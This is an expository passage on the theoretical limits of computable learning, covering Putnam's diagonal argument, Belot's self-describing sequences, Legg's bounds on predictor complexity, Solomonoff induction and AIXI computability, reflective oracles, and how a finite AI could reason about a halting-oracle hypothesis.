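In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that no computable learner can learn to predict every computable sequence. This limit holds even if a program generates everything the learner observes, with no halting oracle involved. So a programmer who limits an AI to computable hypotheses can't include all of them, at least if the AI must always be able to calculate its predictions. Solomonoff induction does include them all, but no program can carry it out.

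### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam was criticizing the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formula for the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis. Sterkenburg (2018) explains in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that Putnam treated such a formula as the design of a learning machine and set two conditions for the "cleverest possible" one. The machine must eventually detect any computable pattern, because human scientists would, and a computer must be able to calculate its predictions. Putnam showed that no formula meets both conditions.

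Laplace's rule from the previous section can serve as a toy predictor. After n symbols, of which k are 1s, it gives the next symbol a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being 1. We can now generate a sequence by writing 0 whenever the rule gives 1 a probability above one half, and writing 1 otherwise:

1. Before any symbols, the probability of a 1 is 1/2, so we write 1.
2. After 1, the probability is 2/3, so we write 0.
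3. After 10, the probability is 2/4, so we write 1.
4. After 101, the probability is 3/5, so we write 0.

This continues forever, producing the sequence 101010 and so on. The rule never gives the next symbol a probability above one half, so it loses at least one bit per symbol on a very simple pattern.

The programmer could add an exception that assigns 90% probability to continued alternation whenever the record has at least two symbols and has alternated from the start. The same procedure then gives a different sequence. After 10, the improved predictor assigns 90% probability to 1, so we write 0. The record no longer alternates from the start, so the exception never applies again, and the whole sequence is 1001101010..., which alternates from the fifth symbol on. Another exception would fix this case, but the new predictor would also have an opposite sequence.

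The argument works for any learner whose predictions a program can calculate. A program generates the opposite sequence by repeatedly running the learner on the symbols so far and adding a symbol that the learner gives a probability of at most one half. If the program can only approximate the probabilities, it may be unable to tell whether a probability is exactly one half, but it can always find a symbol with a probability below 0.51. The opposite sequence is therefore computable, and the learner never becomes confident of the right symbols.

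Every computable sequence has a computable learner that predicts it perfectly, since a programmer can build the sequence's program into the learner. Putnam's argument shows only that no single computable learner works for all of them.

Carnap didn't accept that a learner must detect every computable pattern. Putnam's example was the law that the prime-numbered positions in a sequence are red. Carnap thought no physicist would seriously consider such a law, and wanted to allow only laws in which each observation depends on a fixed number of observations just before it. If such a law determines every symbol with certainty, the sequence must eventually repeat, and a program can learn all such sequences, so the argument depends on how much we require of the learner. Putnam answered that existing scientific methods could establish the law about primes, so any adequate account of those methods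 must cover it.

### Why no program can list the programs that always answer

Putnam's result implies that no computable learner can learn every computable sequence. A learner could do so if it had a list of all the programs that output such sequences, but no computable learner can generate that list. With the list, the learner would predict at each stage using the first program that agrees with the observations so far. The observations would eventually contradict every wrong program ahead of the first right one, so from some point on the learner would use a program that is always right.

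A program is total if it answers 0 or 1 for every whole number it receives. A total program describes an infinite sequence whose nth symbol is the program's answer for n. Suppose some program L lists total programs. We can write a program D that takes a number n, uses L to find the nth program on the list, runs that program on n, and outputs the opposite answer. D is total, because every program on the list always answers. But D's sequence differs from the nth listed sequence at the nth symbol, so no program for D's sequence is on the list. Therefore, no program can list total programs for all the computable sequences.

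An algorithm can easily list all programs, total or not, by going through every possible text in order of length. D is also on this list, at some position d. When given d as input, D has to run itself on d, so it never halts. This causes no contradiction, because the list now includes programs that don't halt on some inputs. Removing them would require deciding whether a program halts on every input, which is harder than the halting problem.

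A learner that works through the complete list has to handle these programs. Suppose the first program to agree with the record has still not given its next symbol after a billion steps. The learner may wait forever if it doesn't move on, but if it does, it may abandon a program that is correct but slow. A computable rule for when to move on makes the learner total, so it has an opposite sequence that it can't learn.

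Sterkenburg's 2026 chapter makes a similar point about approximating Solomonoff induction. Someone who has to issue a prediction can't refine the approximation forever, so they need a rule for when to stop. If the rule is computable, so are the predictions, and Putnam's argument applies to them. If it isn't, a computer can no longer carry out the approximation.

### Where the hypotheses come from

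Putnam thought that only formulas like Carnap's had this defect, and that the ordinary method of science avoided it. Scientists propose hypotheses over time, and at each stage they accept the earliest proposal that agrees with all the data. This method eventually accepts any true computable hypothesis, as long as somebody proposes it.

Sterkenburg objects that the method relies on an outside supply of hypotheses. If a program generates that supply, it can't include every computable hypothesis, because the program would be a list of the kind that D rules out. Putnam knew this, and accepted that any method whose next prediction depends only on past observations would share the defect. The ordinary method of science avoids it only if inventing hypotheses is a separate, uncomputable process, perhaps creative intuition. It's hard to see how anyone would find out whether human invention is uncomputable.

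Even if it is, a Bayesian learner could use the same supply. Every computable hypothesis is included in some computable Bayesian learner and in some computable version of Putnam's method, but no single computable learner of either kind includes them all. Sterkenburg concludes that Putnam's argument works against any universal learning machine, not as an objection to Carnap in particular.

### Sequences that give away their own program

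A learner that sometimes fails to answer can learn sequences that no total learner (one that always answers) can. The philosopher Gordon Belot compares the two kinds in *Mechanical Turkeys*. The learner sees a computable sequence of 0s and 1s and, before each symbol, either predicts it or runs forever without answering. It learns the sequence if only finitely many of its predictions are wrong or missing.

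Belot's main example is the class of self-describing sequences. If all programs are numbered, a sequence is self-describing when it begins with exactly k zeros before its first 1 and program number k outputs the whole sequence. For example, if program 5 outputs a sequence beginning with 000001, that sequence is self-describing. These sequences are easy to learn. The learner predicts 0 until it sees a 1, counts the zeros, and uses the program with that number for all later predictions. It makes one mistake, at the first 1.

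To output such a sequence, a program has to print as many zeros as its own number. This is possible by Kleene's recursion theorem. Under the theorem, if a computable recipe turns every number k into a sequence, then for some k, program number k outputs the sequence that the recipe gives for k.

No computable learner by enumeration can learn all the self-describing sequences. Such a learner has a list of sequences that a single program can compute, and it predicts with the first one that matches the record. If nothing on the list matches, it stops answering. We can assume that it always answers, because we can add every finite string followed by endless zeros to the list, and the learner still learns everything it learned before. For each k, take the sequence that starts with k zeros and a 1 and continues with the opposite of whatever the learner predicts. For some k, program k outputs this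 sequence, which makes the sequence self-describing. The learner by enumeration gets every symbol after the first 1 wrong, while the learner that counts zeros makes a single mistake.

This proof uses only the fact that the learner always answers, so it applies to every total learner. It doesn't apply to the learner that counts zeros, which isn't total. If that learner sees k zeros and then a 1, and program k never answers, the learner waits forever.

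The learner succeeds only because each sequence encodes its own program in the numbering that the learner uses, which sequences in nature are unlikely to do. But Belot argues that the advantage of learners that may fail to answer doesn't depend on such coding tricks, and cites a learner that Karlis Podnieks described in 1975. After n symbols, Podnieks's learner runs all the programs numbered up to log₂ n side by side. It waits until one of them reproduces all n symbols and outputs another, then predicts that symbol.

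Suppose program 15 is right. It joins the search after 2^15, or 32,768, symbols, and from then on the learner always answers. By the millionth symbol, the learner has tried only about 20 programs, and it never reuses one that has made a wrong prediction. So it has failed at most about 32,788 times, or 3.3% of the time. By the billionth symbol, the share of failures is at most 0.0033%, and it approaches zero on every computable sequence. The learner may never stop making mistakes, because new programs keep joining the search, and one that has matched every symbol so far may answer before the right program does.

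Putnam's construction can't produce an infinite opposite sequence for this learner. If it could, the sequence would be computable and the learner would be wrong about every symbol, which contradicts what Podnieks proved. So the learner must stop answering at some point during the construction.

A different construction shows that even learners of this kind can't learn every computable sequence, if learning means making only finitely many mistakes. It starts with any record and searches the possible continuations until the learner makes a prediction after one of them. It adds that continuation to the record, followed by the opposite of the prediction, and repeats. If at some stage no continuation produces a prediction, the learner fails on every computable sequence that begins with that record. Otherwise, the construction produces a computable sequence on which the learner makes infinitely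 many mistakes.

### What a computable Bayesian has to give up

If a computable learner can learn a class of sequences, some computable Bayesian learner can learn it too. Belot proves this by turning any computable learner into a prior, and the construction works even if the original learner sometimes produces no output.

The Bayesian's probability that the next symbol is 0 depends on what the original learner predicts from the record and how many steps of computation it takes. If the learner predicts 0 after one step, the probability is 0.51. If it predicts 0 after two steps, the probability is 0.501, after three steps 0.5001, and so on. A prediction of 1 after the same number of steps puts the probability below one half by the same amount. If the learner never answers, the probability is exactly one half. A program can calculate all these values to any accuracy, because after many steps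 without an answer the probability must be very close to one half, whatever happens later. Whenever the original learner makes a prediction, the Bayesian considers the predicted symbol more likely.

Such a Bayesian can predict every symbol correctly and still have a log loss only slightly lower than if it had treated the symbols as fair coin tosses. It never gives a symbol a probability above 0.51, so it loses at least 0.97 bits per symbol. Over a million symbols, that is about 971,000 bits, compared with a million bits for the coin-toss hypothesis.

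A better construction can't avoid this entirely. Suppose a computable Bayesian became confident on every self-describing sequence, so that its probability for the right symbol approached 1. We could then make a learner that predicts 0 when the probability of 0 is above some threshold between 0.5 and 1, and 1 when it is below. If the probability equals the threshold, a program that can only approximate the probability might never settle on a prediction. But Belot shows that for each computable prior there are thresholds that its probabilities never equal. With such a threshold, the learner would always make a prediction and would learn every self-describing sequence, which no total learner can do. So a computable Bayesian that learns all these sequences must remain unsure on some of them. For any margin, however narrow, there is a self-describing sequence on which its probability for 0 falls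 within that margin of one half infinitely often.

It may also be unable to use everything it knows. Suppose the Bayesian knows that the data are computable, so it gives computable sequences a total probability of 1, and it gives every finite record some positive probability. There are only countably many computable sequences, so every record must be the start of one that has positive probability. The Bayesian would eventually predict that sequence correctly, so any record can be extended until the Bayesian favours one symbol. A program can search for such an extension, add it, then add the symbol that the Bayesian considers less likely, and repeat. If the program's output starts with k zeros and a 1, the recursion theorem again makes the sequence self-describing for some k, and the Bayesian makes infinitely many mistakes on it.

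A computable Bayesian that learns every self-describing sequence must therefore give some probability to the data being uncomputable, even if it knows they are computable. The objection about coding tricks has more force here, because Belot's proof concerns self-describing sequences. Belot conjectures that a computable Bayesian that uses its knowledge that the data are computable can't match Podnieks's learner, whose share of mistakes approaches zero on every computable sequence, but nobody has proved this.

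These Bayesians can at least calculate how their probabilities change with the evidence. Every finite record has positive probability, so the probability of the next symbol is a ratio of two computable numbers, and a program can do the division. Belot cites Ackerman, Freer and Roy's *Noncomputable Conditional Distributions* (2011) for other settings, in which no computer can carry out Bayesian updating.

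Putnam also wanted the learner's language to be rich enough to state any scientific hypothesis, and sequences of symbols are not rich enough for that. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) studies learners that assign probabilities to sentences about whole numbers as well as to observations. In Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir's framework, every true sentence of arithmetic has probability 1 and every false one has probability 0. Like arithmetical truth, these probabilities are beyond every level of the arithmetical hierarchy. Gaifman and Snir therefore required only that the probabilities of simple statements about observations be definable. Mercier and colleagues object that this removes the reason for including arithmetic in the language.

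They propose a weaker framework, based on what can be proved from the axioms of Peano arithmetic. It allows probabilities that arithmetic can define, but none that a program can compute. A program that calculated such probabilities to within a quarter could act as Taylor's arbitration oracle, which no program can be. If a program halts with output 0 or 1, the sentence "the output is 1" has a probability equal to that output, so checking whether the estimate is above one half would give the right answer.

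### How complex a powerful predictor must be

No program can learn every computable sequence, but one might learn all the simple ones. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), the AI researcher Shane Legg asks how long a predictor must be to learn every sequence with a Kolmogorov complexity of at most n bits, meaning every sequence that a program of at most n bits can output.

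A predictor of slightly more than n bits is enough. It stores h, the number of programs of up to n bits that produce infinite sequences. To predict the next symbol, it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have produced enough output, then uses one whose output matches the record. Once the record is long enough, only the h programs that never stop producing symbols can produce that much output, so the predictor does not have to wait for any others. The number h plays a similar role to the count that replaced a million halting answers in the previous section. For n = 1,000, h takes up about 1,021 bits, and the rest of the predictor has a fixed length.

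A predictor that learns every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits must be longer than about n − c bits, where c is the length of the few instructions needed to reverse a predictor's output. A program can generate a predictor's opposite sequence by running the predictor and reversing each prediction, so the opposite sequence of a 500-bit predictor has a complexity of at most 500 + c bits. The predictor gets every symbol of that sequence wrong, so it can't learn all sequences up to that complexity.

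A short predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. A program that always predicts 0 learns any sequence that starts with a million random symbols and continues with zeros. But to cover all sequences up to a high complexity, a predictor needs a lot of built-in information that it can't learn even with unlimited data and computing time.

Legg uses this result to derive a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Given a consistent formal system, such as the usual axioms of mathematics, and a large number n, a program can search through all proofs in the system for one showing that some predictor p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, and print p if it finds one. This program is short, because it needs only the axioms, some fixed instructions and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits. But p can't have a description much shorter than n bits, so the search must fail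 for large enough n. Such predictors exist, but beyond a certain n nobody can prove from those axioms that any particular program is one of them. Legg estimates that this limit is around n = 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms and programming language.

Legg also shows that a successful general learner can be simple. A single short predictor learns every sequence that some program can generate fast enough, with the first n symbols taking fewer than 2^n steps once n is large. After n symbols, this predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps. It then finds the first program, in a fixed order, that has reproduced the symbols so far and printed another, and predicts that next symbol. The sequences it fails to learn all take longer to compute. One of them is the sequence that always contradicts its predictions. Generating that sequence by running the predictor would be far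 too slow, since after 100 symbols the predictor needs up to about 2^202 steps for its next prediction. Some short predictor will still succeed if 2^n is replaced with any faster-growing computable function, such as 2^(2^n). The computable sequences that require a complex predictor are therefore extremely slow to compute.

### Learning from random examples

The opposite sequence is especially hard for a learner because each symbol depends on the learner's last prediction. In many practical problems, such as deciding whether a scan shows a tumour, the learner sees randomly chosen examples with their correct labels and needs a rule that is usually right about new ones. Soloveichik (2008), in *Statistical Learning of Arbitrary Computable Classifiers*, proves that a computable learner can approximately learn every computable rule in this setting.

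The learner tests all programs side by side on the examples. Programs later in the list have to pass more tests, because with so many candidates some bad ones will do well by chance. Suppose we want at least a 99% chance of getting a program that is wrong on less than 1% of new examples. Program number 1,000 then has to be right on 1,892 examples, and program number 1,000,000 on 3,274. The learner outputs the first program to pass all its tests. If no other program passes first, the correct one eventually will, so the learner always finishes. The list can include programs that never answer, because the learner doesn't wait for any one program.

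Soloveichik uses Putnam's method to construct a computable rule that simulates the learner and sets its labels to make learning slow. For this one rule, changing only how often different examples appear can make the learner draw arbitrarily many examples, with high probability. Here the learner still succeeds, but no limit on the number of examples holds for every distribution.

The limit is missing only because the learner must be computable. A learner with a halting oracle could test the programs in order and skip any that would never halt on an example. If the correct rule were program 1,000, this learner would never need more than 1,892 examples. A computable learner has to move on to later programs while slow ones are still running, and later programs require more examples.

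### How strong an oracle would be enough?

With a halting oracle, a learner can also learn every computable sequence by enumeration. It uses the oracle to check whether each program in a list halts on every position observed so far, and discards programs that don't halt or that give a wrong value. Every incorrect program listed before the first correct one is eventually discarded, so the learner settles on a program that computes the sequence.

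Leonard Adleman and Manuel Blum, in *Inductive inference and unsolvability*, show exactly how much help the learner needs to find a program for any computable function in the limit, given the function's values one after another. This task has the same degree of unsolvability as many other problems. An oracle is strong enough for it exactly if the oracle is "high", meaning that the halting problem for programs that can call the oracle is at least as hard as the halting problem for programs that can call a halting oracle. The halting oracle is high, but so are some weaker oracles that can't solve the halting problem.

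Donald Martin proved that an oracle is high if and only if it lets a program calculate some function that eventually exceeds every computable function. This fits Legg's result about slow sequences. If we use such a function as the time limit in Legg's short predictor, every program that generates a computable sequence will eventually finish within the limit, so the predictor learns all computable sequences. A computable learner cannot calculate a time limit that is long enough for all of these programs.

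A weaker requirement lets the learner switch between different programs forever, as long as all of them are correct from some point on. Cholak et al. prove in *Degrees of Inferability* that an oracle whose "yes" answers a program can list still has to be high to meet this requirement, and they report evidence that the same is true of every oracle. Any learner that needs such an oracle also has an opposite sequence, which a program with the same oracle can compute.

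## Does a wider class of hypotheses close the gap?

A learner whose hypotheses are all programs gives a true halting oracle zero probability. In the same post as the story about the aliens' boxes, Dai considered fixing this by giving the learner more hypotheses, and found that the same problem recurs with a more powerful oracle.

Suppose the AI protecting Earth used a prior over machines that can call a halting oracle. A short program for such a machine reproduces the box's answers, so the AI would start with a positive probability that the box is always right, and would be nearly sure of it after enough correct answers. But the aliens might offer a better box, which decides whether programs that can call a halting oracle stop. No program for the AI's machines reproduces all of this box's answers, so the AI would give zero probability to the claim that the better box is always right, however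 many correct answers it saw. A prior over machines that can call the better box fails in the same way on a box that decides whether programs for those machines stop.

### A prior over set-theoretic descriptions

Dai had earlier proposed skipping all these levels. His prior measures an object's complexity by its shortest description in the language of set theory, which can express almost all of mathematics, instead of by its shortest program. With an alphabet of n symbols, each description of l symbols adds n^(−l) to the object's weight. For example, if the alphabet has 50 symbols, a 20-symbol description adds about 10^(−34). Set theory can define the halting sequence and the answers of each better box in the series, so his prior gives them all some weight.

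The prior still assigns probability zero to a device that decides the truth of every set-theoretic statement. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of set theory picks out exactly the true statements of set theory. If one did, we could use it to construct a statement that is true exactly when the formula classes it as untrue. The device therefore has no finite description in this language. Dai thought such a device very unlikely but not impossible, so a probability of zero seemed wrong.

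Dai later gave a second argument, based on a paradox about definitions, in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*. Take any probability distribution P over the whole numbers, and let x be the smallest number to which P gives a probability below 2^(−1000). Such a number exists because there are infinitely many whole numbers and their probabilities add up to at most 1. That definition of x is short, so a prior that favours short descriptions should give x a probability much higher than 2^(−1000). P gives x less than that, so P is not the prior we wanted. If the definition of P is very long, x no longer has a short description, but we can choose a far smaller threshold. Dai used 1 divided by a number too large to write out in digits.

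One commenter objected that Solomonoff induction wouldn't count this as a description of x, because nobody can use it to compute x. Dai replied that uncomputable physics might allow someone to build a device that finds x and shows it to us. Another commenter suggested that we should count the output of any such device as computable. But this amounts to replacing P with a wider prior, which gives too little weight to some other number with a short definition.

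The set-theoretic prior also has values that nobody knows how to determine. A commenter asked about the description "0 if the continuum hypothesis is true, otherwise 1". The continuum hypothesis is a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms neither prove nor refute. Dai answered that the description adds to the weight of 0 if the hypothesis is true and to the weight of 1 if it is false. He compared not knowing which is the case to being unable to calculate Solomonoff's prior, and hoped that a general theory of uncertainty about mathematics would cover both.

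In 2005 Dai suggested three possible conclusions: nobody can formalize induction, people haven't yet found the right formalism, or the intuition that such devices deserve some probability is mistaken. The argument about x supports the first, but only for someone who agrees that every short definition deserves a substantial probability, whether or not a program can use it. Reflective oracles, which came ten years later, are the most developed attempt to find the right formalism. King's defence of Solomonoff induction fits the third conclusion, since it requires only good predictions.

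### The obstruction in exact form

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, states the problem for every deterministic oracle, meaning one that always gives the same answer to the same question. For any such oracle A, the class of semimeasures that a program with access to A can approximate from below has an optimal member, which dominates the others as M dominates the semimeasures that ordinary programs define. A program with access to A can approach the optimal member's predictions in the limit, but can't calculate them to a stated accuracy. A program with a stronger oracle, one that solves the halting problem for programs that call A, can calculate them. But the stronger oracle defines a larger class, and a program with access to it can't calculate the predictions of that class's optimal member.

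The reason is Putnam's diagonal argument, which Leike and Hutter (2015) combine with dominance in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* to show that M is uncomputable. Suppose a program with access to A could calculate the optimal predictions. Another program with access to A could then generate a sequence by always choosing a symbol with a predicted probability below 0.51. After 110 symbols, the predictor would have given the sequence so far a probability below 2^(−100). But this sequence belongs to the class, so the predictor must give every initial part of it at least some fixed positive probability. If that minimum is 2^(−100), the contradiction appears by the 110th symbol, and a smaller minimum just requires more symbols.

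### How uncomputable are Solomonoff induction and AIXI?

Leike and Hutter also work out how far Solomonoff induction is from being computable, which depends on how one treats programs that print a few symbols and then nothing more. One can keep these programs in the mixture (as M does), apply Solomonoff's normalization, or remove them.

| Version of the mixture | Probability of a string | Prediction of the next symbols |
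|---|---|---|
| M | Approximable from below | Limit computable |
| M, normalized | Limit computable | Limit computable |
| M without the programs that stop printing | Approximable from above with a halting oracle | Limit computable with a halting oracle |

The third version is harder because it requires knowing which programs print forever. A program prints forever if, for every n, there is a step by which it has printed n symbols, and whether this holds is a question on the second level of the arithmetical hierarchy. Leike and Hutter prove that none of the three versions is easier than the table shows, although for the third they prove this only for particular universal machines.

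They argue that any ideal model of learning should be at least limit computable, because a theoretical answer is useless if no ordinary machine can approximate it. Limit computability is the highest level such a machine can reach. M and its normalized version are limit computable, but the third version is not for those machines.

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, extends Solomonoff induction from prediction to action by choosing the actions with the highest expected reward under a mixture of programs. Leike and Hutter show in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) that AIXI is not limit computable, but that for any margin ε > 0, there is a limit-computable agent whose expected reward is within ε of the best possible.

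Ties between actions show why the margin helps. Suppose a program keeps improving its estimates of the rewards from two actions, and always chooses the one with the higher estimate. If the actions are equally good, the estimates may keep changing order, so that the choice never settles. If the program instead switches only when the other action looks better by more than ε/2, then once the estimates have nearly stopped moving, it settles on an action that is at most ε worse than the best.

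### Schmidhuber's criterion for universes

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber had already proposed limit computability as a requirement in 2000, but for the world instead of the learner. His *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* treats a theory of everything as a probability distribution over possible histories of the universe. He requires that some program, given any beginning of a history, produce estimates that converge on the probability of that beginning.

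This allows some uncomputable worlds. One of Schmidhuber's examples is a universe with simple laws and apparent noise that is really the halting sequence. No program can print this history if it has to get every symbol right the first time, but a program that can revise its output can, because the halting sequence is limit computable. Schmidhuber calls an object formally describable if some program produces it this way, revising each symbol only finitely many times. The aliens' first box meets this standard. If the nth bit of noise depended on whether program n halts on every possible input, no program's revisions would settle on the right history.

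Schmidhuber gave two reasons for not going further. The first is that people may reasonably ignore distributions that nobody can describe. This depends on what counts as a description, since "program n halts on every input" is a clear definition that Dai's prior would accept. The second is that no program can determine, even in the limit, which revising programs will settle and which will keep changing some symbol forever. A mixture of all revising programs would therefore have no formal description in Schmidhuber's sense, although each program that settles does describe something. The second reason seems better for a theory of learning because it is based on what an ordinary computer can approach.

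The criterion still doesn't provide a learner for all the worlds it allows. Schmidhuber's paper includes a proof by Hutter that no limit-computable measure dominates all the others, so the same obstruction appears here too. Such a measure does exist for a narrower class, whose programs may revise their output only upwards, so that 0110 can become 0111 but not 0101. Schmidhuber also conceded that if our universe's noise came from one of these more complex sources, we might never be able to show it. He thought a prior that favours universes a computer can generate quickly was more plausible.

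### Oracles that answer at random

The obstruction holds for deterministic oracles. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids it by letting the oracle give some of its answers at random. The paper was written to explain how ideal reasoners could predict one another. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose the players are programs with unlimited computing power that have each other's code. If each runs the other to predict its choice, neither ever finishes. A halting oracle doesn't solve this, because it only answers questions about programs that don't call an oracle, and each opponent now calls one.

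A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Does program T output 1 with probability greater than p?" T may toss coins and call the same oracle. If T always outputs 0 or 1, the oracle must answer "yes" when the probability is greater than p and "no" when it is smaller. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

The hardest case seems to be a program that asks about itself and does the opposite. Let T ask whether T outputs 1 with a probability greater than one half, and then output 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle answers "yes" with probability x, T outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. We can try different values of x:

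- If x is 1, T never outputs 1, so the oracle should have answered "no".
- If x is 0.7, T outputs 1 with probability 0.3. This is less than one half, so the oracle should always answer "no", and x should be 0.
- If x is 0.3, T outputs 1 with probability 0.7, so the oracle should always answer "yes", and x should be 1.
- If x is 0.5, T outputs 1 with probability 0.5. This is exactly the p in the question, so the oracle may answer at random.

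Every value except 0.5 leads to a contradiction, so every reflective oracle must answer this question yes or no with equal probability. Similarly, each player in matching pennies chooses heads half the time. Neither can do better by changing its strategy alone, a situation called a Nash equilibrium.

If a program sometimes fails to answer, the oracle assigns the missing probability to 0 or 1 in a consistent way. Every program with access to the oracle therefore defines a proper measure, so a list of all these programs is also a list of all the measures in the class. Computable measures, like total programs, have no such list.

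In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) use this list to construct a predictor that dominates every measure in the class and itself belongs to the class. A program with the oracle can calculate the predictor's probabilities to any accuracy. It uses the oracle to test whether the probability of a 1 is greater than 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the result, and so on. Ten tests narrow the probability to an interval of width 1/1,024. If the probability exactly equals a tested value, the oracle's answer is random, but either answer leaves the right value at the edge of the remaining interval.

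Someone can still write a program that tries to produce the opposite of what the predictor expects. The program asks the oracle whether the predictor gives 1 a probability greater than one half, and writes 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Whenever the predicted probability isn't exactly one half, the program writes the less likely symbol, and the predictor loses more than one bit. If the program's description is 100 bits long, dominance limits the predictor's expected extra loss to 100 bits, so on average the program writes the less likely symbol fewer than 100 times. At every other step, the probability is exactly one half and the oracle may answer at random. In the long run, the program's output is very close to fair coin tosses, which nothing else in the class can predict much better.

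### A limit-computable reflective oracle

Each answer of a reflective oracle can affect what the right answers to other questions are, so it isn't obvious that one oracle can satisfy all the conditions at once. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that one can, but their proof doesn't show how to find it. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give a procedure that an ordinary computer can run:

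1. Take the first k questions in a list of all questions, and write down a table that gives a probability of answering "yes" to each, in multiples of 2^(−k).
2. Run the programs in these questions for k steps, using the table in place of the oracle, and see whether the results already contradict the table.
3. If they don't, extend the table to one more question and finer probabilities. If they do, try another table, going back to shorter ones when all the extensions of a table have failed.

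Each k has only finitely many tables. By König's lemma, if a table can't be extended forever, all its extensions fail by some finite length, so the procedure eventually abandons it. The entries therefore settle one after another on the answers of a true reflective oracle, though nothing shows when an entry is final. Leike and colleagues proved this for programs that output 0 or 1, and Wyeth and colleagues extended it to any finite set of outputs.

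Leike and colleagues also conclude from this result that reflective oracles can't serve as halting oracles. Suppose a program could use a limit-computable reflective oracle to solve the halting problem. It could then work out the oracle's limit-computable values to any stated accuracy, by checking whether later guesses will ever differ much from the current one. The program could therefore calculate how the oracle would answer a question about the program itself, without asking that question, and then do the opposite. The calculation involves no chance, so the contradiction that random answers had removed would return. Leike and colleagues add that a similar argument shows that no program can compute a reflective oracle.

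In Dai's story, an AI that used the new predictor with a limit-computable reflective oracle would still have to give zero probability to the first and simplest of the aliens' boxes being right forever. If it gave this a positive probability, a program with the oracle could extract the halting sequence from the AI's predictions, as in the argument about M, but no such program can solve the halting problem. The AI's class of hypotheses is larger than the class of computable measures, but the new members mostly help with predicting other reasoners that have the same oracle.

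### A class that its own predictor defines

The reflective class is closed, meaning that it contains every hypothesis a program can compute from the forecasts of its best predictor. With a deterministic oracle, the best predictor for a class always makes predictions that the oracle can't calculate, so hypotheses built from those predictions may fall outside the class. Kusum proves that, with a reflective oracle, one can also choose an optimal predictor such that the class consists of exactly the hypotheses computable from that predictor's forecasts.

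The construction stores the other hypotheses in forecasts that the predictor will rarely have to make. It uses the forecasts that follow the records 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on. Any sequence begins with at most one of these records, the part up to and including its first 0. There are infinitely many records, so the forecast after each one needs to store only one probability p from one hypothesis. The predictor does this by forecasting a 1 with probability 1/3 + p/3. For example, if p is 0.6 for the record 110, the forecast after 110 is about 0.533. A program recovers p by multiplying the forecast by 3 and subtracting 1.

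On any one sequence, the change affects at most one forecast. The new forecast gives each symbol a probability of at least 1/3, so the change adds at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, to the predictor's loss, and the predictor remains optimal. However, to recover a whole hypothesis, a program needs the forecasts the predictor would make after records that never occur.

Closure provides part of what Dai asked for, because the learner's own predictions no longer require a hypothesis class one level higher. But it doesn't give all learners one natural class to use, since different reflective oracles can assign different outputs to the same program when it doesn't halt. Two players who rely on an oracle to predict each other must therefore share the same one.

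A bounded learner can't have such an oracle either. An AI on an ordinary computer can run the procedure with the tables and treat the current entries as the oracle's answers. But if a computable rule determines when it stops to make a prediction, Putnam's argument applies again.

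## Can a finite learner use a hypothesis that it cannot compute?

An ordinary computer can store the sentence "this box is a halting oracle", although no program can work out all of the box's answers. The programmer of 2012, who thought that such a model would be useless to an AI, is right if the AI wants to calculate every prediction, because no program can do that for an uncomputable hypothesis. Deriving some of the consequences or choosing between actions may require much less.

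### Deriving one answer from another

To reason about the box, a program needs a description of it in a formal language. It can take the axioms of Peano arithmetic and add, for each number n, the axiom "the box answers 'halts' to question n if and only if program n halts". A few lines of code can generate as many of these axioms as needed, and an ordinary proof search can draw conclusions from them.

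Suppose program G checks the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. G halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Program W checks the odd numbers 7, 9, 11 and so on, and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of three primes. The AI asks about G, and the box answers "never halts". If the box is a halting oracle, the AI can derive the answer for W:

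1. G never halts, so every even number from 4 up is the sum of two primes.
2. If n is an odd number from 7 up, then n − 3 is an even number from 4 up, so it is the sum of two primes p and q.
3. Therefore n = 3 + p + q, which is a sum of three primes. (For example, 21 − 3 = 18 = 5 + 13, so 21 = 3 + 5 + 13.)
4. W never finds the number it is looking for, so the box must answer "never halts" for W.

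The AI doesn't need to know in advance whether either program halts. It also learns that no ordinary computer will ever find a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, so it can cancel any search for one.

Other relations between answers are mechanical. Let "p or q" be the program that runs p and q side by side and stops as soon as either stops. An oracle that answers "halts" for p must also answer "halts" for "p or q".

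The AI can even use the hypothesis to choose its questions. Suppose the AI wants to know which of seven programs halt. It can write a program that runs all seven side by side and stops once four of them have stopped, then ask the box whether this new program halts. If the answer is "halts", at least four of the seven halt, and the AI asks the same question about six. If the answer is now "never halts", it asks about five. If the answer is "halts", exactly five of the programs halt. The AI then finds out which five by running all seven until five have stopped, as with the counts described earlier. In the same way, 20 questions are enough for 1,048,575 programs. At one question an hour, that takes 20 hours, while asking about each program separately would take about 120 years. The AI also needs time to run the programs, which could be enormous.

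The programmer could reply that a computable hypothesis supports the same reasoning. "This box is right about every program of up to a million bits" has computable predictions, because some finite table contains them all, and it implies the same relations between answers about programs up to that length. But no AI could calculate those predictions in practice. An AI would have to derive consequences from a description, as it does for the true oracle, and the description without a length limit is simpler to work with.

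These derivations can't show that the box is a true oracle, because Kosoy's false oracle also satisfies every relation that a program can prove from the axioms of Peano arithmetic. That false oracle gives the answer "halts" for C, a program that searches for a contradiction.

### Probabilities for unproved halting claims

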